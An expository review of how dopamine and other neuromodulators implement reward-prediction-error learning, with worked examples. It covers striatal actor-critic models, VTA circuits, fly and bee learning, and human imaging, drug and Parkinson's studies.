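In an actor-critic model, the critic learns to predict value, the actor learns to choose actions, and the critic's prediction error trains both. Researchers usually place the critic in the ventral striatum, sometimes together with the amygdala, and the actor in the dorsal striatum and the motor areas of the cortex.

Collins and Frank (2014), in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, split the actor in two. For each action, G (for "go") represents the strength of connections onto D1 neurons and N (for "no go") the strength of connections onto D2 neurons. With reward r and predicted value V, the rules are:

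δ = r − V

V ← V + αδ

G ← G + αGδ

N ← N − αNδ

G and N appear on both sides because a stronger connection makes the striatal neuron more active, and the three-factor rule multiplies learning by that activity. If V starts at 0, G and N start at 1, and every learning rate is 0.1, two rewarded trials and one unrewarded trial give:

| Trial | Reward | Error | V afterwards | G afterwards | N afterwards |
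|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.17 | 1.18 | 0.83 |

The tendency to choose an action is a weighted difference between G and N, and the dopamine level at the moment of choice sets the weights. After the second trial, equal weights of 1 give 1.20 − 0.82 = 0.38. If high dopamine changes the weights to 1.5 for G and 0.5 for N, the tendency rises to 1.39. If low dopamine swaps those weights, it falls to −0.63, even though the learned values of G and N are the same.

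In this model, dopamine therefore has one role in learning and another in motivation. Collins and Frank use the model to explain how dopamine drugs change the balance between learning from gains and learning from losses in Parkinson's disease.

Optogenetic experiments support both roles. In one that Collins and Frank describe, researchers stimulated either D1 or D2 neurons in the striatum just after a mouse had acted. The mouse later repeated the action after D1 stimulation and avoided it after D2 stimulation, even when dopamine receptors were blocked. In another, researchers stimulated the neurons on one side of the brain as the mouse chose. D1 stimulation made the mouse favour the opposite side, and D2 stimulation made it favour the same side. The size of the effect depended on recent rewards, as if the stimulation had changed the value of the action rather than forced a movement.

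Multiplying by G and N makes the two actors specialise. G distinguishes most clearly among good options, and N among poor ones. Lowet and colleagues found a similar division between optimistic D1 and pessimistic D2 neurons.

*Learning the payoffs and costs of actions* shows that the multiplication also causes a problem when an action first requires effort and then brings a reward. Suppose the errors settle at −0.5 for the effort and +0.5 for the reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, each round multiplies both G and N by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. After 1,000 rounds, only 8 per cent of each remains, so the model gradually loses what it had learned about a well-practised action.

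In *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, Jaskir and Frank (2023) prevent this by lowering the learning rates as the model becomes more certain and by rescaling the errors. Their version also raises dopamine where rewards are common and lowers it where they are rare, so that choice relies on whichever actor suits the situation better. In simulations, it chose better than standard models, especially when rewards were rare and there were many possible actions.

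### Why both pathways are active together

In the textbook account, a mouse turns left because D1 neurons promote the left turn while D2 neurons suppress the right turn. Recordings do not fit this well, since D1 and D2 activity tends to rise and fall together. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues point out in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025) that the textbook pattern would also cause incorrect learning. If the left turn ends badly, dopamine falls, and connections onto the recently active D2 neurons strengthen. Those neurons suppress the right turn, so the mouse becomes more likely to turn left again. Collins and Frank's model avoids this by assuming that only the connections for the chosen action change, but it does not explain how the brain restricts learning to them.

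Lindsey and colleagues propose that once the brain has chosen an action, the striatum receives a copy of the command. The copy excites both the D1 neurons that promote the action and the D2 neurons that suppress it. In their simplest model, the difference between D1 and D2 activity determines the choice, but the sum determines learning:

change in (D1 − D2) ∝ δ × (D1 + D2)

Suppose D1 activity for the left turn is 0.6 and D2 activity is 0.4, so the difference is 0.2 and the sum is 1. If the copy adds 0.5 to each, the difference is still 0.2 but the sum is 2. The mouse then learns twice as much about the action it took, and the copy does not interfere with its next choice.

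In simulations, the textbook version failed when the only feedback was punishment for errors, whereas the new version learned from either reward or punishment. The researchers then looked at recordings from freely moving mice. Just before an action, the D1 neurons associated with it were more active than usual and the D2 neurons less active. Once the action began, both types became more active, as the model predicts. The same pattern appeared in four mice in which the researchers had recorded both types at once. But these mice were not learning a task for reward, so the recordings support the proposed pattern of activity but do not show that learning depends on it.

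The copy would also let the striatum learn from actions that another region, such as the motor cortex, had chosen. This learning requires an error that compares the outcome with the value of the action taken, not just the value of the state. A model with this kind of error matched the relationship between dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum and the mice's behaviour better than standard TD learning did.

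### A circuit that calculates the difference

These models explain how the striatum could use an error but not how the brain calculates it. Inhibitory neurons in the VTA may do part of this calculation. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes recordings in which these neurons signalled expected reward but barely responded when reward was delivered or omitted. Switching them on or off showed that they subtract from the activity of dopamine neurons. But a TD error also requires comparing value now with value a moment ago.

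Campbell and colleagues looked for that comparison in the loop between the VTA and the lateral accumbens. They first replaced reward with stimulation of dopamine axons in the accumbens, adjusted for each mouse to match the dopamine released by a drop of water. One odour led to stimulation on 75 per cent of trials and another to nothing. In five mice, dopamine gradually began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the stimulation did not come. The response to expected stimulation also shrank. None of this happened in three control mice without the light-sensitive channel.

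The new responses were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the stimulation, which covered a small area on one side of the brain, may have been too weak, or that natural rewards provide something it lacked. The experiment therefore shows that dopamine release can start this kind of learning, but not that it accounts for all learning from real rewards.

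In striatal neurons at the stimulated site, by contrast, the response to the paired odour grew and stayed higher throughout the trial, as a prediction of value would. Imaging in other mice showed this change in D1 neurons but not in D2 neurons, which is consistent with dopamine bursts strengthening connections onto D1 neurons. The D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine stimulation itself, so they seemed to signal the prediction rather than the reward.

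The researchers next stimulated D1 neurons directly in mice that had not learned the task. They used seven patterns, which the table groups by shape:

| Stimulation of D1 neurons | Dopamine response |
|---|---|
| Steady at 20 pulses a second, for one or two seconds | Brief rise at the start, dip at the end |
| Steady at 5, 10 or 20 pulses a second, for three seconds | The same, with dopamine below baseline in between; larger changes at higher rates |
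| Rising from 0 to 40 pulses a second | Small rise, then a large dip at the end |
| Falling from 40 to 0 pulses a second | Large burst, then a long period below baseline |

The D1 neurons followed the stimulation, while dopamine followed its changes. A biphasic filter describes this conversion. It gives recent D1 activity a positive weight and slightly earlier activity a negative weight, then adds them:

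dopamine response = γ × D1 activity now − D1 activity a moment ago

Suppose D1 activity is 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0 in successive tenths of a second, and γ is 0.94 per step. The dopamine response is then 0.94, −0.06, −0.06 and −1. This is a burst much like the response to a cue, followed by a level just below baseline and then a dip much like the response to a missing reward.

The filter predicted 81 per cent of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it. It also described the firing of single VTA dopamine neurons, so the calculation happens before dopamine release. The filter needed one such subtraction to match the data, and adding more did not improve the fit. Fixing γ at 1, which makes the filter a pure measure of change, gave a worse fit because it could not reproduce the below-baseline dopamine during steady stimulation.

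The best estimate of the discount factor, γ, was 0.53 per second, or about 0.94 per tenth of a second. Masset and colleagues' data from mice waiting for water gave a similar figure of 0.56, but Sousa and colleagues' data gave about 0.9. With a γ of 0.53, a reward five seconds away is worth only 4 per cent of an immediate one, so this circuit alone could not make an animal patient. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the balance between the positive and negative parts of the filter varies among dopamine neurons, giving them different discount factors.

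Researchers tested the circuit with real rewards by using a drug to silence the lateral accumbens in six trained mice. The dopamine response to an odour that predicted water fell, and the response to the predicted water rose sharply. The response to unexpected water did not change. These results are as expected if the accumbens supplies the prediction, and they make the evidence for the theory less dependent on artificial stimulation.

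How the circuit subtracts is still unclear. D1 neurons are inhibitory and connect directly to the VTA, yet stimulating them initially excited dopamine neurons, within 50 to 100 milliseconds. The D1 neurons probably inhibit other inhibitory neurons, which lets the dopamine neurons fire. A slower route then probably inhibits the dopamine neurons. Fatigue in these neurons cannot easily explain the dip after the rising pattern, because that pattern had barely excited them.

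The filter had a similar shape in the dorsal striatum, which suggests that the calculation is widespread. The estimates of γ there were closer to 1, which would mean a longer time horizon, but the difference was not significant. Recordings in rats suggest the opposite, with the shortest time horizon in the dorsolateral striatum, so the filter may not set an animal's time horizon by itself.

*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports further doubts from other researchers. Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, notes that the experiments measured facial movements but did not test whether the stimulation changes an animal's choices. Since the mice were awake, other brain regions could also have contributed. Namboodiri says the results do not completely rule out ANCCR, because it also involves calculating a difference between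 the current and previous states. The circuit makes it harder to argue that the brain cannot calculate a TD error, but animals could still use TD errors alongside other ways of learning.

### Teaching a deep network

Most of these models start with a fixed set of cues and learn the value of each. An animal new to a task also has to discover which cues matter. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere et al., 2025) followed this process in 40 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel to move the pattern to the centre. The task stayed the same from the first day, and 30 of the mice learned it, typically in about 19 days.

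Some mice learned to use the patterns on both sides. Others learned only that a pattern on the right, for example, called for one choice, and made the other choice whenever they did not see it there. The two strategies could be equally accurate. A mouse's early preference for one side predicted which strategy it would use weeks later.

Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum rose only for patterns that the mouse had learned to use, even when the mouse was equally accurate on both sides. Suppose a mouse chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time on each side but uses only the right-hand pattern. An ordinary RPE would be 0.2 when reward arrives on either side. An error based only on the patterns the mouse uses would be 0.2 on the right but 1 on the left, where no pattern predicts the reward. The recorded dopamine signals resembled this partial error.

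When the researchers inhibited dopamine release in this region throughout training, five mice stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, although they still became faster. In five other mice, which had learned to use one side, the researchers stimulated dopamine axons after wrong choices. This reduced accuracy only for the pattern that the mouse used. When the researchers gave water after wrong choices instead, behaviour also changed on trials with the other pattern or no pattern. A pulse of dopamine in this region therefore does not affect learning in the same way as a reward.

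The researchers reproduced these results with a deep network, meaning one with more than one layer of adjustable connections. The first layer determines how strongly the network represents each pattern, and the second links that representation to a choice. Along one path, the prediction is the product of the two connection strengths, and each changes by

learning rate × error × strength of the other connection

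With an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, two connections of strength 0.1 gain 0.01 each, while two of strength 0.5 gain 0.05 each. Learning is therefore slow at first, and a small early advantage for one path can grow into a lasting strategy. A network with a single adjustable layer did not reproduce the one-sided mice or the long period at chance accuracy.

A deep network trained by one overall error could reproduce the mice's behaviour, but not the different effects of dopamine and water. To reproduce those effects, the network needed separate partial errors in its second layer for the patterns and for the unchanging features of the task. In Lee and colleagues' feature-specific model, by contrast, the striatum adds the partial errors together before learning from them.

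The deep network still needs an overall error to train its first layer, which Liebana and colleagues compare to the cortex. They did not find this signal in their recordings from the striatum. Dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum responded to patterns on the opposite side if the mouse had learned to use them, but it barely responded to reward, even at the start of training.

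## Other neuromodulators, and reward learning in insects

Dopamine is one of several neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how large groups of neurons respond and learn. Others include serotonin, which reaches the striatum from the dorsal raphe nucleus in the brainstem; acetylcholine, which the striatum makes itself; and noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), which reaches most of the cortex. If these chemicals also affect how animals learn from reward, even a complete theory of dopamine would not fully explain reward learning.

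### Serotonin as dopamine's opponent

Dopamine dips signal negative errors only weakly. Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, proposed that serotonin supplies the negative part:

total error = dopamine signal − serotonin signal

In the theory of Daw and colleagues, dopamine carries the ordinary TD error and serotonin slowly tracks the average reward per moment. Suppose juice worth 1 arrives without warning at one moment in five, so the average is 0.2. The total error is then 0.8 when juice arrives and −0.2 when it doesn't. If the juice stops, the serotonin signal takes time to fall, so the total error stays negative for a while. They link this to the frustration that animals show when a run of rewards ends. They also speculate that brief serotonin responses signal errors in predicting punishment.

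Daw and Dayan later helped develop the theory of vigour in which tonic dopamine, not serotonin, tracks the average reward. Few experiments at the time could show which chemical tracked it.

In 2024, Robert Malenka's group at Stanford tested the broader idea that dopamine and serotonin oppose each other. According to The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning*, dopamine release in the medial shell of the accumbens rose when mice consumed a reward, while serotonin release fell. The researchers then used two colours of light to damp the dopamine neurons and stimulate the serotonin neurons at the same time. The mice failed to learn a conditioning task, whereas either change alone only weakened learning. When the researchers altered release in the accumbens core, mice preferred a corner where they received more dopamine and less serotonin to corners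 where they received only one of these changes.

The mice also drank less sugar water during the double treatment, so the treatment may have made the reward less attractive rather than prevented learning from it. Dayan told The Transmitter that the results partly match the 2002 theory. The match is incomplete because that theory's slow signal should rise during a run of rewards. Malenka doubts that the opposition holds throughout the brain.

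Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons*, identified D2 neurons as a site where the two signals could interact. In slices of the medial shell, dopamine excited D1 neurons and inhibited D2 neurons. Serotonin excited D2 neurons but did not significantly affect D1 neurons. The researchers then disabled the gene for one serotonin receptor in D2 neurons. These mice developed a stronger preference for a place where they had received a low dose of cocaine, which raises both dopamine and serotonin levels. Disabling the gene in D1 neurons had no such effect. Serotonin can therefore limit reinforcement by acting on D2 neurons, even if dopamine release stays the same.

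### Serotonin and patience

A different proposal is that serotonin helps animals wait. In *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018) trained mice to hold their noses in a port until food came. On some trials no food came, and the researchers measured how long the mice waited before giving up, with and without stimulation of serotonin neurons.

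| Chance and size of reward | Delay before food | Wait without stimulation | Wait with stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, one pellet | 3 seconds | 6.95 seconds | 7.89 seconds |
| 25%, one pellet | 3 seconds | 5.69 seconds | 5.67 seconds |
| 25%, three pellets | 3 seconds | 6.20 seconds | 6.19 seconds |
| 75%, one pellet | 6 seconds | 11.00 seconds | 12.23 seconds |
| 75%, one pellet | 2, 6 or 10 seconds | 13.51 seconds | 18.05 seconds |

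Stimulating serotonin neurons made mice wait longer for food when they had a 75 per cent chance of one pellet, but not when they had a 25 per cent chance of three. The two options are worth the same on average, so serotonin did not simply make the expected reward seem larger. The effect was greatest when the mice could not predict when food would come.

Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that serotonin raises an animal's confidence that a reward will come. As in Starkweather and colleagues' task with uncertain water, a mouse should become less confident the longer it waits. If it starts 75 per cent confident and has received no food by the time four-fifths of rewards would normally have arrived, the chance that food is still coming is 38 per cent. If serotonin raises the starting confidence to 90 per cent, that chance is 64 per cent, so the mouse has more reason to stay. The effect lasts longer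 when the delay is variable, because the chance falls slowly, whereas with a fixed delay it drops almost to zero soon after the food is due.

Fonseca, Murakami and Mainen (2015), in *Activation of Dorsal Raphe Serotonergic Neurons Promotes Waiting but Is Not Reinforcing*, found that stimulating serotonin neurons made mice wait longer but neither attracted nor repelled them. Restraint and patience may look the same in behavior, but a punishment signal should also be unpleasant, so the result counts against serotonin being a general punishment signal. However, stimulating the whole dorsal raphe nucleus could hide opposite effects in different targets.

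Serotonin's response to reward does seem to differ between target regions. Dolan (2024), a science journalist, describes a study in which serotonin in the dorsomedial striatum rose for rewards and their cues, and more so for rewards the mice valued more. Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, argue that serotonin neurons signal the value of the near future, which could explain why theories based on reward, surprise or salience each fit only some of the recordings. This account alone would not explain why serotonin in the medial shell falls at a reward.

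### Acetylcholine and the window for learning

Most of the striatum's acetylcholine comes from cholinergic interneurons, which make up only one or two per cent of its neurons but branch densely. They fire steadily, and in the dorsal striatum they typically pause when a reward or its cue appears, just as dopamine rises. Acetylcholine and dopamine have opposite effects on striatal output neurons, so many researchers think that the pause lets dopamine change connections. The three-factor rule would then need another term:

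change in strength = learning rate × eligibility trace × dopamine error × window

The window is 1 during a pause and close to 0 otherwise. The same dopamine burst could then cause learning at one moment and only affect movement at another.

Neuroscience News' *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine’s Role* describes a 2026 study that supports this idea. Rats learned which sounds signalled how much water would come and where. When dopamine rose during an acetylcholine pause, it predicted changes in the rats' later behaviour and in the firing of striatal neurons. When the two chemicals rose together, dopamine predicted the rat's next movement but not a lasting change in firing. The two timings often differed by only tens of milliseconds. A stronger test would be to fill in the pause artificially and see whether learning stops.

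Other recordings do not show the required match. *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors* reports that in the dorsolateral striatum of rats, a cue to move caused a cholinergic pause followed by a dopamine pulse that was unrelated to RPE. In the ventral striatum, dopamine did follow RPE, but the cholinergic neurons fired more, without a consistent pause. Either learning from dopamine errors does not generally require a pause, or the ventral striatum follows a different rule.

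Acetylcholine pauses also occur without reward. Krok and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic dopamine and acetylcholine dynamics in the striatum of mice*, found that dopamine and acetylcholine rise and fall about twice a second in the dorsal striatum of mice that are not doing a task. Their relative timing is the same as after a reward. If a dopamine rise during an acetylcholine dip were enough for learning, the striatum would learn almost constantly. The eligibility trace might limit learning to recently active connections, or the striatum might respond only to unusually large changes.

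Krok and colleagues found evidence that inputs from outside the striatum coordinate the rhythm. It did not depend on dopamine and acetylcholine acting on each other within the striatum.

### Can acetylcholine release dopamine?

Mohebi and colleagues proposed that dopamine release can rise without extra firing in the midbrain. Such a rise would need a local trigger, and acetylcholine is the leading candidate. Liu, Kramer and colleagues (2022) showed that cholinergic neurons can start spikes in the far ends of dopamine axons, but this mechanism may not produce the signals that researchers see during behaviour.

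In *Dopamine and glutamate regulate striatal acetylcholine in decision-making*, Chantranupong, Beron and colleagues (2023) prevented cholinergic neurons from releasing acetylcholine in the ventrolateral striatum of mice. Dopamine responded to reward as before. Dopamine had a clearer effect on acetylcholine, suppressing it through D2 receptors, and mice that lacked this control made worse decisions.

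In *Dopamine and acetylcholine correlations in the nucleus accumbens* (2025), Costa and colleagues tested the idea in the region for which Mohebi's group had proposed it. They measured dopamine and acetylcholine as rats approached a reward, and found that dopamine ramped up without a matching change in acetylcholine. The two were positively correlated in some phases of the task, negatively correlated in others and uncorrelated in the rest. Mohebi's group had seen the activity of cholinergic neurons ramp up during approach, but neuronal activity is not the same as acetylcholine release, and the two studies used different tasks.

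Local dopamine release may still matter elsewhere. Miller-Hansen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thalamus orchestrates local acetylcholine-dependent dopamine release in the learning striatum* that inputs from the thalamus trigger it in the dorsomedial striatum.

### Noradrenaline and unexpected change

A learner should react differently to a cue that has always been unreliable than to a reliable cue that suddenly stops working. In 2005 Angela Yu and Peter Dayan called the first case expected uncertainty and the second unexpected uncertainty. They proposed that acetylcholine in the cortex, which comes mainly from the base of the forebrain, signals expected uncertainty, while noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty and prompts the animal to relearn.

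Suppose a cue is normally right 80 per cent of the time, there is a 1 per cent chance that the rules have just changed, and after a change the cue is right only half the time. If the cue then fails five times in a row, Bayes' rule raises the chance of a change to about 50 per cent. If the cue is normally right only 60 per cent of the time, the same five failures raise it to just 3 per cent. Failures are weaker evidence of change when the animal already expects them, so the two signals must work together.

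Detecting a change can justify a higher learning rate. If a cue worth 1 stops predicting reward, its value takes 22 trials to fall below 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.1, but only four at a rate of 0.5. Noradrenaline would then determine how much a dopamine error changes the value, without replacing that error. This would fit Mah and colleagues' finding that dopamine release in the accumbens core did not track rats' learning rates.

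Yu and Dayan's theory accounts for the result of a 1990 experiment by Devauges and Sara, in which rats first learned a maze by position and then had to use visual cues instead. A drug that increases noradrenaline release helped them switch sooner. But the drug acts throughout the brain for much longer than a single surprise lasts, so it may just have made the rats more alert. Briefly silencing noradrenaline neurons after a change in the rules would be a more specific test of the theory.

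### How a fly stores a memory

Fruit flies learn to avoid an odour paired with shock and to approach one paired with sugar. They store these memories in the mushroom body, which contains about 2,000 odour-responsive Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each odour activates only a small fraction of these cells. Kenyon cells connect to 34 output neurons, many of which make the fly more likely to approach or avoid an odour. Dopamine neurons divide the mushroom body into 15 compartments, each with its own dopamine supply and output neurons.

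| Main group of dopamine neurons | Typical trigger | What output neurons in the same compartments mostly promote | Result of weakening their inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL1 | Shock | Approach | The fly avoids the odour |
| PAM | Sugar | Avoidance | The fly approaches the odour |

Researchers long believed that dopamine signalled only punishment in flies and that octopamine, the insect equivalent of noradrenaline, signalled reward. *Shocking Revelations and Saccharin Sweetness in the Study of Drosophila Olfactory Memory* explains that a genetic tool that missed many dopamine neurons misled researchers for ten years. Octopamine contributes to some reward learning, but separate groups of dopamine neurons ultimately reinforce both reward and punishment memories of odours.

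Dopamine forms these memories by weakening connections. Suppose that an odour at first drives the approach and avoidance outputs equally, at 10 each. When shock follows the odour, PPL1 neurons release dopamine in compartments that promote approach, which weakens the connections from the Kenyon cells that the odour has just activated. If the approach output falls to 5, the fly avoids the odour. Other odours mostly activate different Kenyon cells, so the fly's response to them changes little. In 2015 Toshihide Hige and colleagues showed that the connections weaken even if the output neuron does not fire. The learning rule therefore has only two factors, Kenyon cell activity and dopamine, unlike the three-factor rule in the striatum.

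Flies can form several memories of a single event. Aso, Herb and colleagues (2012), in *Three Dopamine Pathways Induce Aversive Odor Memories with Different Stability*, found that three types of dopamine neuron each contribute to shock memory, and that the memories they induce last for different lengths of time. Das, Klappenbach and colleagues (2014), in *Drosophila Learn Opposing Components of a Compound Food Stimulus*, trained flies with sugar that contained the insect repellent DEET. The flies formed a short-lived aversive memory that required the same dopamine neurons as shock learning, but they also learned about the sugar. If the brain first combined sugar and DEET into one prediction error, say +1 for sugar and −1 for DEET, the two values would cancel and the flies would learn nothing.

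### Extinction and prediction error in insects

When a fly repeatedly meets a shock-trained odour without shock, it gradually stops avoiding the odour. Johannes Felsenberg, Scott Waddell and colleagues reported in 2018 that this extinction forms a second memory in a compartment for reward. After shock training, the odour drives an avoidance output neuron relatively strongly, and this neuron also excites PAM dopamine neurons. When no shock comes, dopamine from the PAM neurons weakens the odour's connections to the avoidance output. Shock training had already weakened the approach output, so this brings approach and avoidance back towards balance. The fly still has the shock memory alongside the opposing one, although it behaves as if it had forgotten.

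The missing shock therefore acts as a reward, as it should if the fly's dopamine system signals prediction errors. But a full prediction-error system should also respond less to expected outcomes, which should produce blocking. In 2001 Björn Brembs and Martin Heisenberg trained flies with combinations of colours and patterns and found second-order conditioning but no blocking. Failures to find blocking are weak evidence, as the rodent experiments showed, and these flies were learning about sights rather than odours. For now, the evidence best supports the view that learned expectations can trigger or adjust reinforcement signals, rather than the view that each dopamine neuron fully subtracts the expected outcome from the actual one.

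A single honeybee neuron, VUMmx1, comes closer to the classic RPE. Martin Hammer identified it in 1993 and found that it fires when a bee tastes sugar. He gave bees an odour, then injected current into the neuron to make it fire instead of giving them sugar. The bees later extended their mouthparts to the odour, as they do after training with real sugar. They did not learn if the current came before the odour. In later recordings, the neuron came to respond to a trained odour and responded less to the sugar that followed it. Read Montague, Dayan and colleagues based a model of foraging bees on the neuron in 1995, two years before the paper on monkeys. VUMmx1 releases octopamine, so an error-like teaching signal does not have to use dopamine.

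Fly dopamine neurons also affect behaviour immediately. Mohammad, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons that inform Drosophila olfactory memory have distinct, acute functions*, used light to activate dopamine neurons and found that flies moved towards or away from the lit area, depending on which neurons the light activated. The effect did not need the sensory neurons that odour memory requires, so the flies were not just following a newly learned smell. Flies also avoided light that switched off one small group of neurons whose activation attracted them, which suggests that the group's normal activity influences behaviour too. Some of these effects depended on glutamate or octopamine as well as dopamine. Training a fly by activating such neurons can therefore change its behaviour before it has learned anything.

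## Evidence from humans: learning, mood and disorders

People can say how they feel, learn a task in minutes and take drugs that affect dopamine, but researchers can rarely measure dopamine in a human brain. Most human evidence on the RPE account therefore comes from brain scans, drug experiments and patients with a damaged dopamine system.

### Error signals in brain scans

In 2022 Philip Corlett and colleagues pooled 264 imaging studies of prediction errors in healthy adults. Midbrain activity tracked errors in cognitive tasks as well as in reward learning. The insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, responded to reward, social, perceptual and cognitive errors. The midbrain result fits theories in which dopamine signals more than reward errors, although the scans cannot show which midbrain neurons were active. Some of the studies were small or covered only regions where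 researchers expected a signal. Corlett's group tried to correct for this by giving larger studies more weight and comparing the targeted searches with whole-brain searches.

The human midbrain also seems to respond when an expected unpleasant event doesn't happen. Nio et al. (2026), in *Human cerebellum and ventral tegmental area interact during extinction of learned fear*, report that the VTA and the cerebellum interact at that moment. They interpret this as a reward-like prediction error, much as a missing shock acts as a reward in flies.

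None of these scans measured dopamine, because the fMRI signal reflects metabolism in general, as Schonberg (2010) notes. Animal experiments do show that dopamine can affect the signal. When Emily Ferenczi and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats, the fMRI signal in the striatum rose. But other researchers have found that dopamine-related reward signals lower it in visual cortex.

Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague (2016), in *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum*, compared fMRI scans of 54 volunteers playing an investment game with dopamine measurements from 17 Parkinson's patients playing almost the same game during brain surgery. The two signals corresponded in some respects but did not match one to one. The comparison is rough because the groups differed in age and health, and because the fMRI signal took seconds to develop while dopamine changed within half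 a second.

Electrodes on the scalp can track brain activity much faster than a scanner. Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, used them to record from 73 adults who were learning which symbols usually led to the feedback "correct". In the first half of training, a voltage change called the reward positivity appeared after good feedback, but in the second half it appeared at the symbols instead, as TD learning predicts. However, this signal probably comes from the cortex. An earlier study also found that unexpected physical punishment produced it, so some researchers think it reflects salience.

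### Drugs that raise or block dopamine

A drug experiment can test whether the error signal in a scan depends on dopamine. In the best-known one, *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans* (Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues, 2006), 13 healthy people took levodopa and 13 others took haloperidol, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine receptors. Another 13 had already done the task on a placebo. On each trial, people chose between two symbols. In one pair, one symbol had an 80 per cent chance of winning £1 and the other a 20 per cent chance. A second pair had the same chances of losing £1, and a third involved no money.

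The levodopa group won more than the haloperidol group, £66.70 against £61.00 on average, but did not lose significantly less. Striatal responses to wins and missed wins were also larger with levodopa than with haloperidol, but responses on loss trials did not differ significantly between the drugs.

The researchers then used the size of the striatal response to estimate how much a £1 win was "worth" to each group. If it was worth £1 on placebo, it was worth £1.29 on levodopa and £0.71 on haloperidol. The learned values of the two winning symbols should then be:

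| Drug | Better symbol | Worse symbol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levodopa | 0.8 × 1.29 = 1.03 | 0.2 × 1.29 = 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Haloperidol | 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57 | 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.14 | 0.43 |

A larger difference makes the better choice more likely. A standard learning model reproduced people's choices when only these estimates differed between groups. A drug that only made people choose more consistently would improve their choices for wins in the same way, but it should also have helped them avoid losses.

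Later studies have cast doubt on the result. *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males* (2023) reports an attempt to replicate it with similar drugs and the same task. Levodopa did not improve learning, and the drugs had no clear effect on error signals in the ventral striatum. Both drugs instead reduced how much evidence people needed before choosing. The researchers suggest that their 2-milligram dose of haloperidol may have raised dopamine, because haloperidol also blocks the receptors that dopamine neurons use to limit their own dopamine release. Pessiglione's group used only 1 milligram, so haloperidol could have raised dopamine in the original study too.

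*L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* (2024) points out that Pessiglione's groups were small and that striatal signals differed between the two drugs, not between levodopa and placebo. It also cites an experiment on healthy young men in which levodopa weakened the striatal response to positive errors. This may be because such drugs raise dopamine for hours, so brief bursts stand out less against the higher background.

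*Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues, 2017) provides further evidence that dopamine affects these signals. It examines how people adjust to variable rewards. An error of £5 should matter less when rewards usually vary by £15 than when they vary by £5, and midbrain and striatal signals normally adjust in this way. Sulpiride, which blocks D2 receptors, weakened this adjustment and made people's predictions worse. The drug studies support a role for dopamine in the fMRI signal, but not the simple rule that more dopamine means larger errors.

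### Learning from gains and losses in Parkinson's disease

In 2004 Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly tested how Parkinson's patients learn on and off their medication. The patients learned from feedback which symbol to choose in each of several pairs. The best symbol, A, was correct 80 per cent of the time, and its partner, B, only 20 per cent. The researchers then paired A and B with other symbols and gave no more feedback. Someone who had learned mainly from good outcomes should be good at choosing A, while someone who had learned mainly from bad outcomes should be good at avoiding B.

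Patients on medication were better at choosing A than at avoiding B, and patients off medication showed the reverse. Frank explains this by the opposite roles of D1 and D2 neurons. Without medication, dopamine is low, so bursts are weak but dips still have an effect. Medication strengthens the bursts but keeps dopamine receptors active during the dips, so patients learn less from bad outcomes.

Frank's patients were in the same drug state during learning and testing, so the drug might have affected their choices rather than their learning. Tamara Shiner and colleagues separated the two stages in 2012. Patients chose better if they took medication before the test, and taking it during learning made no difference. Healthy people may differ, since *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* (2019) reports that the drug had no effect on choices in a test without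 feedback. Frank's results therefore show that medication changes the balance between gains and losses, but not that it does so by altering prediction errors.

### Dopamine measured directly

Surgeons treat some movement disorders by implanting an electrode deep in the brain. Patients are often awake during the operation, so researchers can record from their neurons while the patients play a game. In 2009 Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues recorded from the substantia nigra of Parkinson's patients and found that likely dopamine neurons fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses.

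Kishida, Saez and colleagues (2016), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, measured dopamine release in 17 Parkinson's patients while they bet on a simulated stock market. Dopamine release reflected both the RPE and how much better or worse the result could have been with a different bet, which the researchers call a counterfactual prediction error.

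Suppose the market rises by 10 per cent and a patient who expected no gain has bet 20 per cent of the money. The patient gains 2 per cent, so the RPE is +2, but a full bet would have earned another 8. If dopamine reflects the RPE minus the missed gain, the result is 2 − 8 = −6, and dopamine falls even though the patient has won. With a full bet, the RPE is +10 and there is no missed gain to subtract, so the result is +10.

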